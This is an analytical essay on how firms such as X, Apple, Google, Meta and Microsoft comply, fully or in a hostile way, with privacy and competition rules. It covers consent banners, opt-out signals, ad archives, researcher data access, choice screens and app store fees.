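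The trend in compliance is more reliable than the estimated share of compliant sites in any one year. In a hand check of 500 sites, the method detected only 53.2% of the banners, partly because the archives are incomplete and partly because they copied sites from American internet addresses. The tool also fails to flag many banners that lack a "reject" button, so the true share of compliant sites in 2024 may have been lower than 30%.

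The study's comparisons between countries also count a "reject" option that visitors can reach only through a settings menu. A firm practising hostile compliance would probably put it there. National regulators disagree about whether the "accept" and "reject" buttons must both appear on the first screen, so such a firm could argue that the wording of the rules allows this.

Other studies report very different rates because they test different things. Dimova and colleagues cite one crawl that found 15% of banners minimally compliant, and another that found at least one violation on 72.2% of websites. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) examined 3,599 web forms that ask for consent and reported violations in 96.8% of them. A rate like that is hard to interpret without knowing which violations it includes. By far the most common, in 89.6% of the forms, was missing information about how to withdraw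 consent, while only 1.4% had options selected in advance.

Crawls can't show whether a design is deliberate or the result of neglect, either. In 2024, 55.16% of banners from the supplier Cookiebot had a "reject" option, compared with 13.39% of those built with Cookies Consent, a free tool. Site owners can change the default design, so some may have removed the option on purpose, while others probably installed a free banner years ago and forgot about it.

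The timing of compliance suggests that many site owners could have complied earlier but waited until the risk of a fine seemed real. At the end of 2021, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google and Meta because their banners had no "reject" button alongside the "accept" button. By March 2022, 16.08% more French sites in the study had become compliant, and another 21.69% followed by September. Neither CNIL's January 2020 guidance nor the end of its grace period in March 2021 had produced a similar rise.

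A CNIL employee co-wrote the study, however, and the international figures are less clear. Across 23 countries, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (r = 0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (r = 0.42), where r = 1 would be a perfect correlation. Slovakia had no recorded cases or guidance of its own, yet 42.74% of its banners had a "reject" option by 2024.

### Browser opt-out signals

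California law lets companies sell personal data until the person opts out. Companies covered by the law must offer a "Do Not Sell" link and respect Global Privacy Control, a signal that a browser can send automatically to every site. As of November 2025, the laws of four states (California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey) required businesses to respect the signal, according to *Technical Report* (2025).

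To test whether a site respects an opt-out signal, researchers switch the signal on, visit the site and check whether it updates the code in which it records the visitor's choice. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) tested the websites of US banks and found 64 that respected the signal, including six that displayed a message confirming the opt-out although the researchers' software had detected no response. It also found that 1,454 banks (70.1%) allowed cookies from other companies on their sites.

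Many of the banks that ignored the signal may not have broken any law. California exempts data that a federal banking privacy law already covers, and smaller banks may fall below the state law's size thresholds.

*PrivAudit* (2026) cites an audit of 500,000 sites that found only about 2% had the "Do Not Sell" link required by California's law. The law covers companies that have revenue above $25 million a year, handle the data of more than 100,000 people in the state, or earn most of their revenue from selling data. An outsider usually can't check these facts, so it's unclear how many of the other 98% were breaking the law. Researchers who audit hiring tools have had the same problem. Some sites also show the link only to visitors from certain places, so a tester elsewhere would wrongly record it as missing.

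Two other audits that *PrivAudit* cites avoid some of these difficulties by following the opt-out further. In one, researchers went through the whole procedure on 330 websites, and nearly 30% of the requests failed. Because these sites offered an opt-out, they would have difficulty arguing that it didn't need to work. The other audit examined the advertising industry's own system for passing on Californians' choices and found that 90% of advertising and analytics domains never read them. A website can therefore record an opt-out correctly and pass a simple test while the companies behind its ads ignore it.

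### Deletion pages hidden from search engines

California requires data brokers, which collect and sell information about people, to register with the state and accept deletion requests. The Markup's *We caught companies making it harder to delete your personal data online* (2025) examined the websites of all 499 registered brokers and found 35 with code telling search engines to leave out certain pages, many of which contained deletion instructions.

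The brokers arguably met the law's wording because the pages existed, but few people were likely to find them. Telesign, a fraud-prevention company, didn't link to its form from its homepage, so consumers had to search about 7,000 words into its privacy policy to find a link.

The code is either on a page or not, so this test makes few errors, and California's privacy agency reproduced the result. It is harder to establish whether a company knew the code was there. Most of the companies that replied said they had been unaware of it. Two said they had added it deliberately, on expert advice, to avoid spam. Twelve companies soon removed the code, which fits an honest oversight, but a company caught in a deliberate trick would probably have done the same.

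A repeat test can help because the companies know about the problem by then. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) reports that eight of the 35 were still hiding their pages in May 2026. A US senator had meanwhile questioned five of the brokers, and all five eventually removed the code.

Of the remaining eight, only Fideo gave an explanation. It said it had kept its form out of search results for technical and consumer experience reasons, and that people could start from its homepage. Fideo clearly knows what the code does, so whether this is hostile compliance depends mostly on whether people can find the form from the homepage. A tester could measure that by asking volunteers to find it.

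### X's advertising archive

The DSA requires public ad archives, which researchers and regulators can search for scams and disinformation. An archive must be reliable, allow searches by several criteria, and keep each ad for a year after its last appearance. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly because its archive failed these requirements. The other grounds were X's paid "verified" badges and its treatment of researchers.

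The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes the tests in unusual detail. The decision first became public through a committee of the US House of Representatives, and the Commission published it in May 2026, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

Users could search X's ad archive only by naming one advertiser, one EU country and a period, so it was little help in finding scams by advertisers nobody had heard of yet. X argued that these were multiple criteria, as the law required, and that all the other large platforms read the law similarly. The Commission answered that a firm cannot use others' failures as an excuse. It had also opened cases about the archives of TikTok and AliExpress.

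The Commission's testers found that every advertiser search on X took three minutes and 20 seconds, even when it returned no results. X's system released a report only after the user's browser had checked for it exactly 100 times, once every two seconds. When the testers sent the 100 checks faster, they got the report in about 15 seconds. Looking up 1,000 advertisers in all 27 EU countries, one search at a time, would take more than 62 days at the normal speed, compared with fewer than five at the faster one.

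X confirmed how long a search took but denied slowing it deliberately. It said it had shortened the wait as far as its technical constraints allowed, and that a redesign would be expensive and might introduce errors. The Commission found no errors in the faster reports and concluded that the delay was intentional.

This test came closer than most to establishing a motive, because it ruled out the possibility that reports took a long time to prepare. Careless programming could still have caused the delay, but X told the Commission that its engineers monitored the waiting time, so it can't claim that it didn't know about the delay.

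The archive was also missing many ads. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher in Paris, collected 31,362 ads that X had shown to 151 users in France and searched the archive for a random sample of 250 of them. It contained only 58%. It contained 52.2% of a sample of 11,045 ads from big advertisers. The main reason was that the archive lost ads from suspended or deleted accounts. That is a serious gap if platforms tend to suspend the accounts that investigators most want to study.

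X objected that the samples were small, came only from France and dated from the DSA's first months. The size of the random sample is not a serious problem, because with 250 ads chance would shift a result by only about six percentage points either way. A better objection is that the 151 users may not have been typical.

X also cited a study by the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst that found the archive accurate. But that study looked for ten ads shown to one user, and did so the day after they appeared. Both results can be right if ads disappear from the archive later, and the Commission saw this happen. In May 2024 it retrieved a report on one advertiser in Germany that listed more than 260 ads. Five weeks later, a report for the same period was empty.

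The DSA also requires an API, an interface that lets software request data directly. The Commission tried X's repeatedly and got an error message, even with an account that cost $100 a month. X blamed a bug, which it said it fixed on 13 July 2024, as soon as it found the cause. That was the day after the Commission issued its preliminary findings and eight months after CheckFirst reported the fault. X's auditors had also failed to get the API to work, yet X cited their overall conclusion that the archive complied.

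Other companies have tried to avoid publishing information about their advertisers. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, Amazon persuaded a court to suspend this duty while the company challenged its status as a very large platform, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the suspension. Courts refused similar requests from pornography sites. In August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which added it to the services with these duties.

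### Researchers' access to platform data

The largest platforms must also give eligible researchers access to publicly available data, so they can study risks such as threats to elections. When this duty began to apply to X in August 2023, X was charging $5,000 a month for its second-highest level of data access. Cheaper subscriptions provided too few posts for most research. X later said researchers could have applied for access by email, but none of those the Commission interviewed had known this.

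X introduced an application form in November 2023. It received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none before 26 January 2024. It rejected many projects because they did not seem to be "solely" about risks in the EU. The DSA does use that word. X argued that, without guidance from the Commission, it had struck a reasonable balance with its own legitimate interests. The Commission thought X's reading was far too narrow and identified 12 rejected projects that appeared to qualify.

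In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta disagreed that it had broken the law (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*).

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) measured which posts were missing from the tools that Meta and TikTok provide for researchers. Bekavac and Mayer used one test account on Instagram during the 2024 US election and another on TikTok during the 2025 German election to browse mostly political posts. They recorded more than 4,000 posts, then looked for the same posts through the research tools.

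*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) also reports from the audit that Meta's tool excluded accounts with too few followers, which alone removed 49.35% of the Instagram posts. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political content. As a result, researchers could not retrieve some of the posts most relevant to election risks, including some with millions of views.

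The tools also left out information about each post. TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser, and Meta's provided 100 of 236. These figures are harder to interpret, because many of the fields never appear on the user's screen and the DSA does not define "publicly accessible" data. However, the missing fields included labels for AI-generated content and signs that a platform had reduced a post's visibility, both of which would help researchers study how the platform works.

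Two accounts cannot represent everything on Instagram and TikTok, and both companies have changed their rules since the test. Instagram posts were also hard to match because Meta's tool uses different identification codes. But Meta's follower threshold excluded so many posts that a few mismatches would barely affect the conclusion.

Platforms defend narrow definitions of public data on privacy grounds. Someone with 50 followers may not expect academics to study their posts. The argument is weaker for posts that Instagram and TikTok had already recommended to strangers. It is weaker still for X, which sold similar access to anyone.

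### What the platforms have changed

X had 90 working days from the December decision to correct its advertising archive and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission approved X's plan on 16 July 2026. X promised better searches and faster responses in the archive, a working API, and free data for eligible researchers (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has six months to deliver them. The promise of faster responses is hard to reconcile with X's earlier claim that technical constraints prevented them.

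X is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes binding commitments Meta made in November 2026. They cover the reporting of illegal content and appeals against moderation decisions, two other subjects of the October 2025 findings. The announcement does not mention researchers' access.

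### When testers need the firm's permission

Outside tests can often show that a legal duty is not having its intended effect, but they seldom show why, because neglect, a bug and a deliberate design can produce the same result. A tester can narrow the possibilities by reporting the problem to the firm and testing again, or by checking whether the firm's technical excuse is true, as the Commission did with X's 200-second wait. Investigators usually have to learn the reason from the firm's documents or staff, or from an admission like Volkswagen's.

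The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagen's cars on the road without the company's help, but testing a platform often requires the platform's cooperation. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) calls this "independence by permission", because platforms can still screen the researchers who apply for public data under the DSA. A platform that chooses its testers or decides what data they see has much of the advantage that Volkswagen gained from a predictable test.

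Researchers can avoid this by scraping, or using software to collect what a website shows its users. Bekavac and Mayer needed their own recordings because they could not use Meta's and TikTok's tools to find what those tools left out. But X's terms of service prohibited scraping, and *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2025) lists that ban among the breaches the Commission found.

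Lawsuits can also deter testers, because even a suit that fails can cost a small organisation a lot in legal fees. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts from the platform for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

Under X's 2026 plan, its terms will no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could still block the researchers by technical means.

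An independent auditor must also check X's changes, but the EU's board of national regulators thought the audit arrangements were inadequate. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, auditors of DSA compliance have mostly checked whether procedures exist. X switched auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round of audits. Bekavac and Palmieri suggest that the new auditor compare the data researchers receive with what users see. If the auditor confirms only that X has an application form and charges no fee, X could pass while researchers still receive a small part of the data.

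## What users and developers do once a remedy is in place

A remedy can pass every outside test and still have no effect because hardly anyone uses it. In 2022, under pressure from regulators, Apple began to let dating apps in the Netherlands, and then all apps in South Korea, take payments outside its system. By October 2022, ten months into the Dutch programme and four months into the Korean one, only one developer had signed up for either. Carson Oliver, the App Store manager, agreed in court that this was roughly correct, according to the contempt ruling that Apple reprints with its petition.

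Low take-up could mean that the firm sabotaged the remedy, that people do not want what it offers, or that they mildly prefer it but stay with what they have out of habit. Only sabotage would suggest hostile compliance, and the take-up figure alone does not show which explanation is correct.

Most developers would have lost money by joining Apple's programmes in the Netherlands and Korea, even if they wanted an alternative to its payment system. Apple gave developers who handled their own payments a discount of three percentage points in the Netherlands and four in Korea, but Bumble, for example, paid more than that for processing. Some developers clearly did want an alternative, since Match Group, the owner of Tinder, had pushed for the Dutch change.

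The same reasoning holds for the handful of American developers who had applied to use links by May 2024, although Apple argued at the time that developers needed longer to take up the offer. All these figures are evidence of obstruction, but Apple's price list had already provided such evidence.

### Windows without Media Player

In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by tying its Media Player to Windows, and ordered it to offer a version without the player. The Commission rejected Microsoft's proposed name, "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition". The new version went on sale in 2005 as Windows XP N, at the same price as the full version. Microsoft reported the next year that it had sold fewer than 2,000 copies in Europe, compared with more than 35 million of ordinary Windows XP.

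The proposed name suggests that Microsoft was not trying very hard to sell the reduced version. But the Commission had not set a lower price for it, and anyone could buy the full version for the same money and install a rival player for free, so shoppers and computer makers had little reason to want the reduced one. Sales would probably have been tiny under any name, and the fault lay mostly in what the Commission had asked for.

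### Browser choice screens

Microsoft's next European remedy was a browser choice screen. From March 2010, it offered rival browsers to Windows users in Europe whose default was Internet Explorer. The Commission reported that people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by that November. Google's Chrome was growing quickly worldwide at the time, though, and many of those people would have switched anyway. Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, criticizes competition specialists for assuming for more than ten years that the screen had worked. The EU later used the same idea for Android phones and in the DMA.

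In May 2011 an update to Windows 7 left out the browser choice screen. About 15 million users did not see it over the next 14 months, and the Commission, which relied on Microsoft's own reports, did not notice. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that it had lost six to nine million downloads. Mozilla had an interest in a high number, but the estimate illustrates how a screen can matter a great deal to a small rival while barely affecting the market as a whole. The episode also shows that a regulator learns little from take-up figures if it relies on the firm to collect them.

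Experiments can show how much a choice screen's design affects which browser people pick, because they keep the people and the browsers the same and change one feature at a time. In *Can browser choice screens be effective?*, Akesson, Luca and colleagues (2023) asked 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland to set up a simulated Samsung phone or Windows computer. Some got a preset browser and the rest saw one of four choice screens, with the browsers in random order.

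When the browser choice screen appeared during set-up, 11% of people chose the device's preset browser (Samsung Internet or Microsoft Edge), compared with 19% when it appeared only after they had clicked on that browser. Moving the preset browser from first to fourth place on the list cut its share by six percentage points, or 38%. Adding descriptions and ratings had a much smaller effect, lowering the combined share of the big companies' browsers, including Chrome, from 73% to 70%.

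Mozilla commissioned this experiment, and people may take less care over a simulated phone than over their own. Still, the random order makes the effect of position hard to dispute. A firm that put its own browser at the top and showed the list late could list every rival browser and still keep many more users.

The DMA's browser choice screens, required on Apple's iOS and Google's Android since 7 March 2024, provided a test on real phones. Apple showed its screen to existing users when they opened Safari, while Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset devices, and only where Chrome was the default.

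*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) estimates how choice screens affected the number of daily Firefox users in the EU. It compares the 27 EU countries with 43 others, week by week from 2022 to 2025. It subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in the EU after March 2024, which removes trends that affected Firefox everywhere. From the fifteenth month onward, Firefox had an estimated 113% more daily users on iOS than it would have had without the screens, but only 12% more on Android.

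Most Android users had never seen the screen, so the Android figure alone is weak evidence that they were happy with Chrome. In one survey, 36% of smartphone users in five European countries planned to buy a new phone within a year. Samsung phones, some of which do not have Chrome as their default, make up about 51% of Android use in the EU. About 36% of users would have seen the screen if every new phone showed it, and about 18% if no Samsung phone did. Dividing the 12% increase by these shares implies that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among people who saw a screen. This rough calculation suggests that limited exposure accounts for much of the gap.

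Apple also changed its design, which at first had a "Not Now" button. A later version removed the button, made users look through the whole list, and appeared again for people whose default was still Safari. This version put the newly chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen, whereas Chrome kept its place there on most Android phones. The estimated effect on iOS was about 12% in the first month, 59% in the tenth and 98% in the thirteenth. The redesign could explain the later rise, although the study did not test that separately.

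Without evidence of what Google expected, the case that its narrower rollout is hostile compliance is fairly weak. The DMA ties the prompt to a person's first use of the browser, which gives Google a serious argument for concentrating on new devices. The prompt's effect also grows as people replace their phones, so Google has delayed the remedy more than defeated it.

Mozilla supplied the data for these results and employs two of the co-authors, and the data cover only Firefox. Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily iOS users across the EU over the period, so it could double that number without seriously threatening Safari.

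### Search engines

Rival search engines have gained much less from choice screens. After the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its restrictions on Android phone makers, Google agreed to let users choose a search engine. From March 2020, new Android phones in Europe offered Google and three rivals, which had to bid for their places. The three highest bidders in each country appeared on the screen, and each paid the fourth-highest bid whenever a user selected its search engine.

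Such an auction favours search engines that earn more from each user over those that more people want. Suppose engine A earns €4 per user and 5% of people would pick it, while engine B earns €6 per user and 1% would pick it. Because engines pay only when someone picks them, A can bid up to €4 and B up to €6, so B wins. If engines paid each time they appeared on a screen, A could bid up to 20 cents and B up to 6 cents, so A would win. Akesson and colleagues cite work by the economist Michael Ostrovsky showing that such details can change the outcome considerably.

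Google dropped the auction in September 2021 and let more rivals appear for free. The auction was a plausible way to ration three places, and the Commission allowed it, but it made the remedy less useful to users and earned Google money from the rivals the remedy was meant to help.

Even so, a fairer screen would probably not have changed much. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They asked one randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted as their default, then guided them through the change. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group chose Microsoft's Bing, even though nobody obstructed them and switching took almost no effort. So if only about 1% of users switch on a search choice screen, that is not evidence of sabotage.

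The other groups help explain why so few switched. The researchers offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% did. Of those who accepted, 33% stayed with Bing when they were later free to choose. That is about 19% of the users who received the offer, or 16 times the share who switched when simply asked. Most of those who stayed said that Bing was better than they had expected, so many people had apparently rejected it without knowing what it was like.

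Habit played a part too. Another group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Two months later, 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing. Of those who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten or felt too lazy to switch back.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that choice screens in Chrome would raise Bing's share of American desktop searches by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year because many strongly prefer Google. They suggest making Bing the default at first, then showing a choice screen once people have tried Bing. They estimate that this would cut Google's share by 15 points with almost no net harm to users.

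The participants were better educated and richer than average, and switching may be harder on a phone. Microsoft also shared Bing's data with the researchers, some of whom are former employees. But the main result agrees with an observational study that Allcott and colleagues cite, in which Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found that the EU's Android screen had only small effects. Vasquez Duque warns that people have misread that study as proof that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share.

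Take-up of rival search engines on Android would probably have been low regardless of how Google complied. The remedy threatened so little of Google's business that the company had little reason to sabotage it, and a firm in that position can comply quite generously without losing much.

### When take-up is high but little changes

High take-up can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results and ordered it to treat rivals equally. Google let rival comparison services bid for places in the boxes of product ads above its results, and hundreds eventually took part. Many were advertising agencies that placed ads for shops and ran a basic comparison site to qualify.

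A shopper who clicked on one of these ads usually went straight to the shop, so the comparison service gained an advertising client but no visitor. Established comparison sites complained that this did little to restore their lost traffic. If the remedy was meant to let comparison sites compete for visitors, the number of services buying ads was the wrong measure of its success, although Google could point to that number and to the shops' wider choice of advertising agents.

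Akesson and colleagues report that Pape and Rossi (2026) found little evidence that rival map services gained traffic after Google changed its map results to comply with the DMA.

### Consent banners

Experiments with consent banners give good reason to doubt the claim, sometimes made by advertisers, that high consent rates show people don't mind tracking. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) reports experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. When the notice was a thin bar at the top of the page, 2.9% of visitors interacted with it. When it was at the bottom, 9.6% did, possibly because it covered the text they wanted to read. Most visitors ignored the notice in either position, so a site that counted silence as agreement could report almost universal consent.

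The choices on the first page of a consent notice affect consent more than the notice's position does. Nouwens and colleagues, who also ran the early survey of British consent banners, tested eight designs on 40 people in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points, while it made no difference whether the notice blocked the page or sat in a banner. The sample was small, but each person saw several designs, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers across designs. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, puts the effect of removing the button at 20 to 30 points.

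If 68% of visitors accept tracking when both buttons are visible, and hiding the "reject" button adds 22 points, the consent rate rises to 90%. The site could say that nine out of ten visitors agreed, although almost a third would have refused if refusing had been as easy. An unusually high consent rate on a site with no visible "reject" button is therefore decent evidence that the design is suppressing refusals. The rate does not measure what people want, because even with two equal buttons many click whichever one makes the banner go away.

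The evidence on position is less consistent. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found that on desktop, fewer people rejected tracking when the banner was a bar at the bottom than when it was a box in the left-hand corner. It found no significant difference on phones, where either design covers much of the screen. A regulator that had to choose would do better to require the button than a particular banner position.

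California's law is partly responsible for the low use of its "Do Not Sell" links. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020) found that significantly fewer people interacted with a plain link than with a banner offering the same choice. A company that provides only the link has done what legislators asked, but it will probably receive few opt-outs.

### After Apple's commission ended

The contempt ruling of 30 April 2025 removed most of Apple's terms for links, which provided the best test of whether those terms had suppressed the use of links. Apple has collected nothing on purchases through links in the United States since then.

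Two days after the ruling, the data company Appfigures predicted in *Should App Developers Switch to Web Payments?* (2025) that the economics would not support widespread use of outside payments. It also suggested that Apple could keep most developers by cutting its fees to between 12% and 18%.

By August 2026, the data company Appfigures estimated that Apple's US commission revenue had fallen 18% since the start of the year (MacRumors' *Apple's US App Store Commission Revenue Down 18% This Year* (2026)). Sensor Tower, another data company, estimated that US App Store spending was 6% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This was the first fall in the ten years Sensor Tower had tracked the figure, and the company attributed it largely to the Epic case (Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple reportedly saw US App Store spending fall for the first time* (2026)).

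Apple's finance chief said in November that weakness in mobile gaming and changes to the company's business model in some countries had held the App Store back (Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026)). Sensor Tower also cited weak consumer spending and economic uncertainty, according to IT之家's *苹果首次承认* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Financial Times*' reporting.

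Comparing the United States with the rest of the world gives a rough idea of how much these other causes explain. Growth in App Store spending fell by 15 percentage points in the United States, from 9% to −6%, and by 10 points worldwide, from 13% to 3%. If we assume the United States accounts for 30% of the total, growth elsewhere slowed by about 8 points. That leaves about 7 points for causes specific to the United States, the most obvious being free links. The true effect could be larger, because Brazil and Japan also forced Apple to loosen its rules in this period, and App Store revenue fell there too.

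Developers also seem to have taken time to switch. The ruling came at the end of April 2025, yet American spending grew by 9% that quarter. So Apple had a point in 2024 when it said that adoption takes time, but adoption rose sharply only after the commission ended.

These estimates measure money leaving the App Store, not how many developers or buyers switched or whether prices fell. Some evidence on individual apps comes from Adapty, which sells subscription tools to app developers. *Web paywalls on iOS, one year in* (Kharlan, 2026) reports that three apps run by Adapty customers tested web payments and got different results. In one app that paid Apple's full 30% commission, 26% fewer users subscribed through the web, but the developer's net income per person who saw the offer rose by 53%.

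On the $10 sale used earlier, a loss of that size would have cancelled out the benefit of a free link. This developer did much better because it redesigned its offer for the web, and revenue per paying user doubled. That result doesn't suggest that customers paid less. Developers may be keeping most of what they save on commission, at least for now.

Even without a count of developers, the change is strong evidence that the earlier figures did not simply reflect a preference for Apple's payment system among American developers and their customers. If they had, removing the commission and the restrictions would have made little difference.

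### Alternative app stores in the EU

The DMA has also required Apple to allow other companies' app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. A few companies, including Epic, opened stores, but they have struggled. The software company MacPaw closed its store, Setapp Mobile, in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complex and changing terms.

Epic said that about 65% of people who began installing its store on an iPhone gave up during a long series of steps and warnings. After Apple shortened the process in the summer of 2025, the share fell to about 25%. These people had already decided that they wanted the store, so weak demand cannot explain the difference. Both figures come from Apple's opponent in court, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to anything except the new process.

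Most iPhone users never start installing another store, though, and Epic's figures don't cover them. Paying on a website takes much less effort and trust than installing a new store and getting apps from it. Android has allowed other stores for years and most people still use Google Play, but that may partly be because Google illegally protected its store, as an American jury found in 2023. Apple's obstacles probably don't explain all of the low take-up in Europe.

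Apple's fees have made it hard to tell how many developers want to use another app store. Under the terms Apple introduced for the DMA, a developer with a very popular free app could owe a fee for each installation even if the app earned nothing. Apple replaced that fee with a 5% commission on sales outside the App Store from 1 October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple kills EU per install fee*. If developers still avoid other stores after a year or two on the new terms, Apple will have a better case that few of them wanted one.

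## Two European cases: Apple's App Store terms and Meta's consent choices

Apple published three sets of EU terms before it arrived at that 5% commission, and Meta has shown its EU users four versions of a choice about advertising. The European Commission or the company's critics objected to each offer, and the company made a somewhat better one months later. The DMA's duties have applied to both companies since March 2024.

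### Apple's terms of January 2024

Apple must open the iPhone to other companies' app stores. It must also let developers, "free of charge", tell users about offers elsewhere and sell to them there.

In January 2024 Apple let developers either keep the old terms, under which large developers generally paid a 30% commission, and do without the new freedoms, or sign new terms covering all their apps in the EU. The new terms cut the App Store commission to 17%, plus 3% for using Apple's payment system, and charged no commission on sales outside the App Store. But they added a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). Apple counted one installation per user per year, including updates, so a developer owed the fee again every year for people who kept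 the app.

Suppose a large company has an app with 5 million EU users and €4 million a year in sales. On the old terms it paid Apple €1.2 million. In a rival store it would pay Apple no commission but would owe €0.50 on each of 4 million installations, or €2 million. Even before the rival store's own charges, leaving would save money only if sales exceeded about €6.7 million. If the company signed the new terms but stayed in the App Store and used Apple's payment system, it would pay €2.8 million.

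Apple said that fewer than 1% of developers would owe the fee. That may well be true, but those developers make the popular apps that a new store needs to attract anyone. Rival stores also had to pay €0.50 for every installation of the store itself, starting with the first. In May 2024 Apple exempted apps that earned nothing and gave small developers a three-year grace period. These changes addressed the complaint that a student with a hit app could go bankrupt, but they didn't help a large company like the one in the example.

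Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, called the plan malicious compliance, and Spotify objected too. The label fits fairly well. The duty to allow other stores does not expressly rule out a fee, so Apple could argue that its plan complied with the wording. But the fees made leaving irrational for many of the most popular apps, and Apple could have calculated this as easily as Epic could.

### The €500 million fine and two more price lists

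The Commission opened an investigation in March 2024 and gave its preliminary view on links in June. It accepted that Apple could charge for bringing a developer a new customer, but thought Apple's fees went beyond what was necessary for that. Because the Commission had read "free of charge" to allow some fee, the later dispute was about how large that fee could be.

In August 2024 Apple let developers on the old terms use links as well. It charged them an "initial acquisition fee" of 5% and a "store services fee" of up to 20%. Spotify complained about the combined fee of up to 25%. With payment costs of 5%, the total could reach 30%, the same as the developer had been paying before.

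In April 2025 the Commission found that Apple had broken the DMA's rule on steering, fined it €500 million and ordered it to remove the restrictions. This decision and the one against Meta the same day were the first to find a gatekeeper in breach of the DMA, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth*. The Commission also issued preliminary findings about Apple's terms for alternative app distribution. Reuters' Mukherjee reports in *Apple changes fees for alternative app stores in EU* that regulators thought the conditions, including the Core Technology Fee, discouraged developers.

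Apple replied in June 2025 with looser rules on links and a more complicated price list. MacTech's *Apple announces lots of changes* (2025) lists three charges on sales through links: a 2% acquisition fee, a store services fee of 5% or 13% depending on how many App Store services the developer took, and a new 5% Core Technology Commission. Developers who chose the cheaper services tier lost features such as automatic app updates. The commission replaced the per-install fee for developers who signed the terms for links, as iClarified explained, but apps in rival stores still incurred a fee of €0.50 per install. Sweeney said that apps with competing payments would be "commercially crippled".

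Apple planned to move every developer to a single model by 1 January 2026. It took nine months longer.

### The August 2026 settlement

Apple (2026) announced the single model on 18 August, and it took effect on 1 October. The model eliminated the per-install fee, the acquisition fee and the store services fee. Apple now takes 26% when a developer uses its payment system, 20% when the developer processes payments itself inside the app, and 15% when the app links to a website. It takes 5% for apps from other stores or the web.

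The next table shows what the example company would owe Apple each year at each step if all its sales went through the named route. It excludes payment costs and any rival store's fees.

| Terms | App Store, Apple's payment system | App Store, link to a website | Outside the App Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the DMA | €1.2m | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| January 2024, new terms | €2.8m | €2.68m | €2.0m |
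| August 2024, old terms with links | €1.2m | Up to €1.0m | Not allowed |
| June 2025, terms for links | €1.2m | Up to €0.8m | €2.0m on the separate terms for other stores |
| October 2026 | €1.04m | €0.6m | €0.2m |

The right-hand column changed most. The cost of leaving the App Store stayed at €2 million for more than two and a half years, then fell by 90%. Links became cheaper in stages, but only the last cut went much below Apple's starting point after the developer's own payment processing costs.

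But most developers do not pay the standard rates. Apple says the "vast majority" pay 15% when they use its payment system, because they belong to one of its programmes for small businesses, mini apps or video. They pay 10% if they process payments themselves or link out. Here is what each kind of developer keeps from a €10 sale, again assuming payment costs of 5%.

| Route | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
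|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment system | €7.40 | €8.50 |
| Developer's own payments in the app | €7.50 | €8.50 |
| Link to a website | €8.00 | €8.50 |
| Outside the App Store | €9.00 | €9.00 |

A small developer gains nothing from a link at these costs, and loses money if even one customer gives up on the way to the website. The discount is five percentage points, and when Apple's staff planned the American terms in 2023, they expected a discount of that size to cost the company nothing. A large developer gains if fewer than 7.5% of its buyers drop out. Large developers account for most of the money, so the settlement is worth more than the number of developers who benefit would suggest, but the link at issue in the April 2025 decision is still of little use to most developers.

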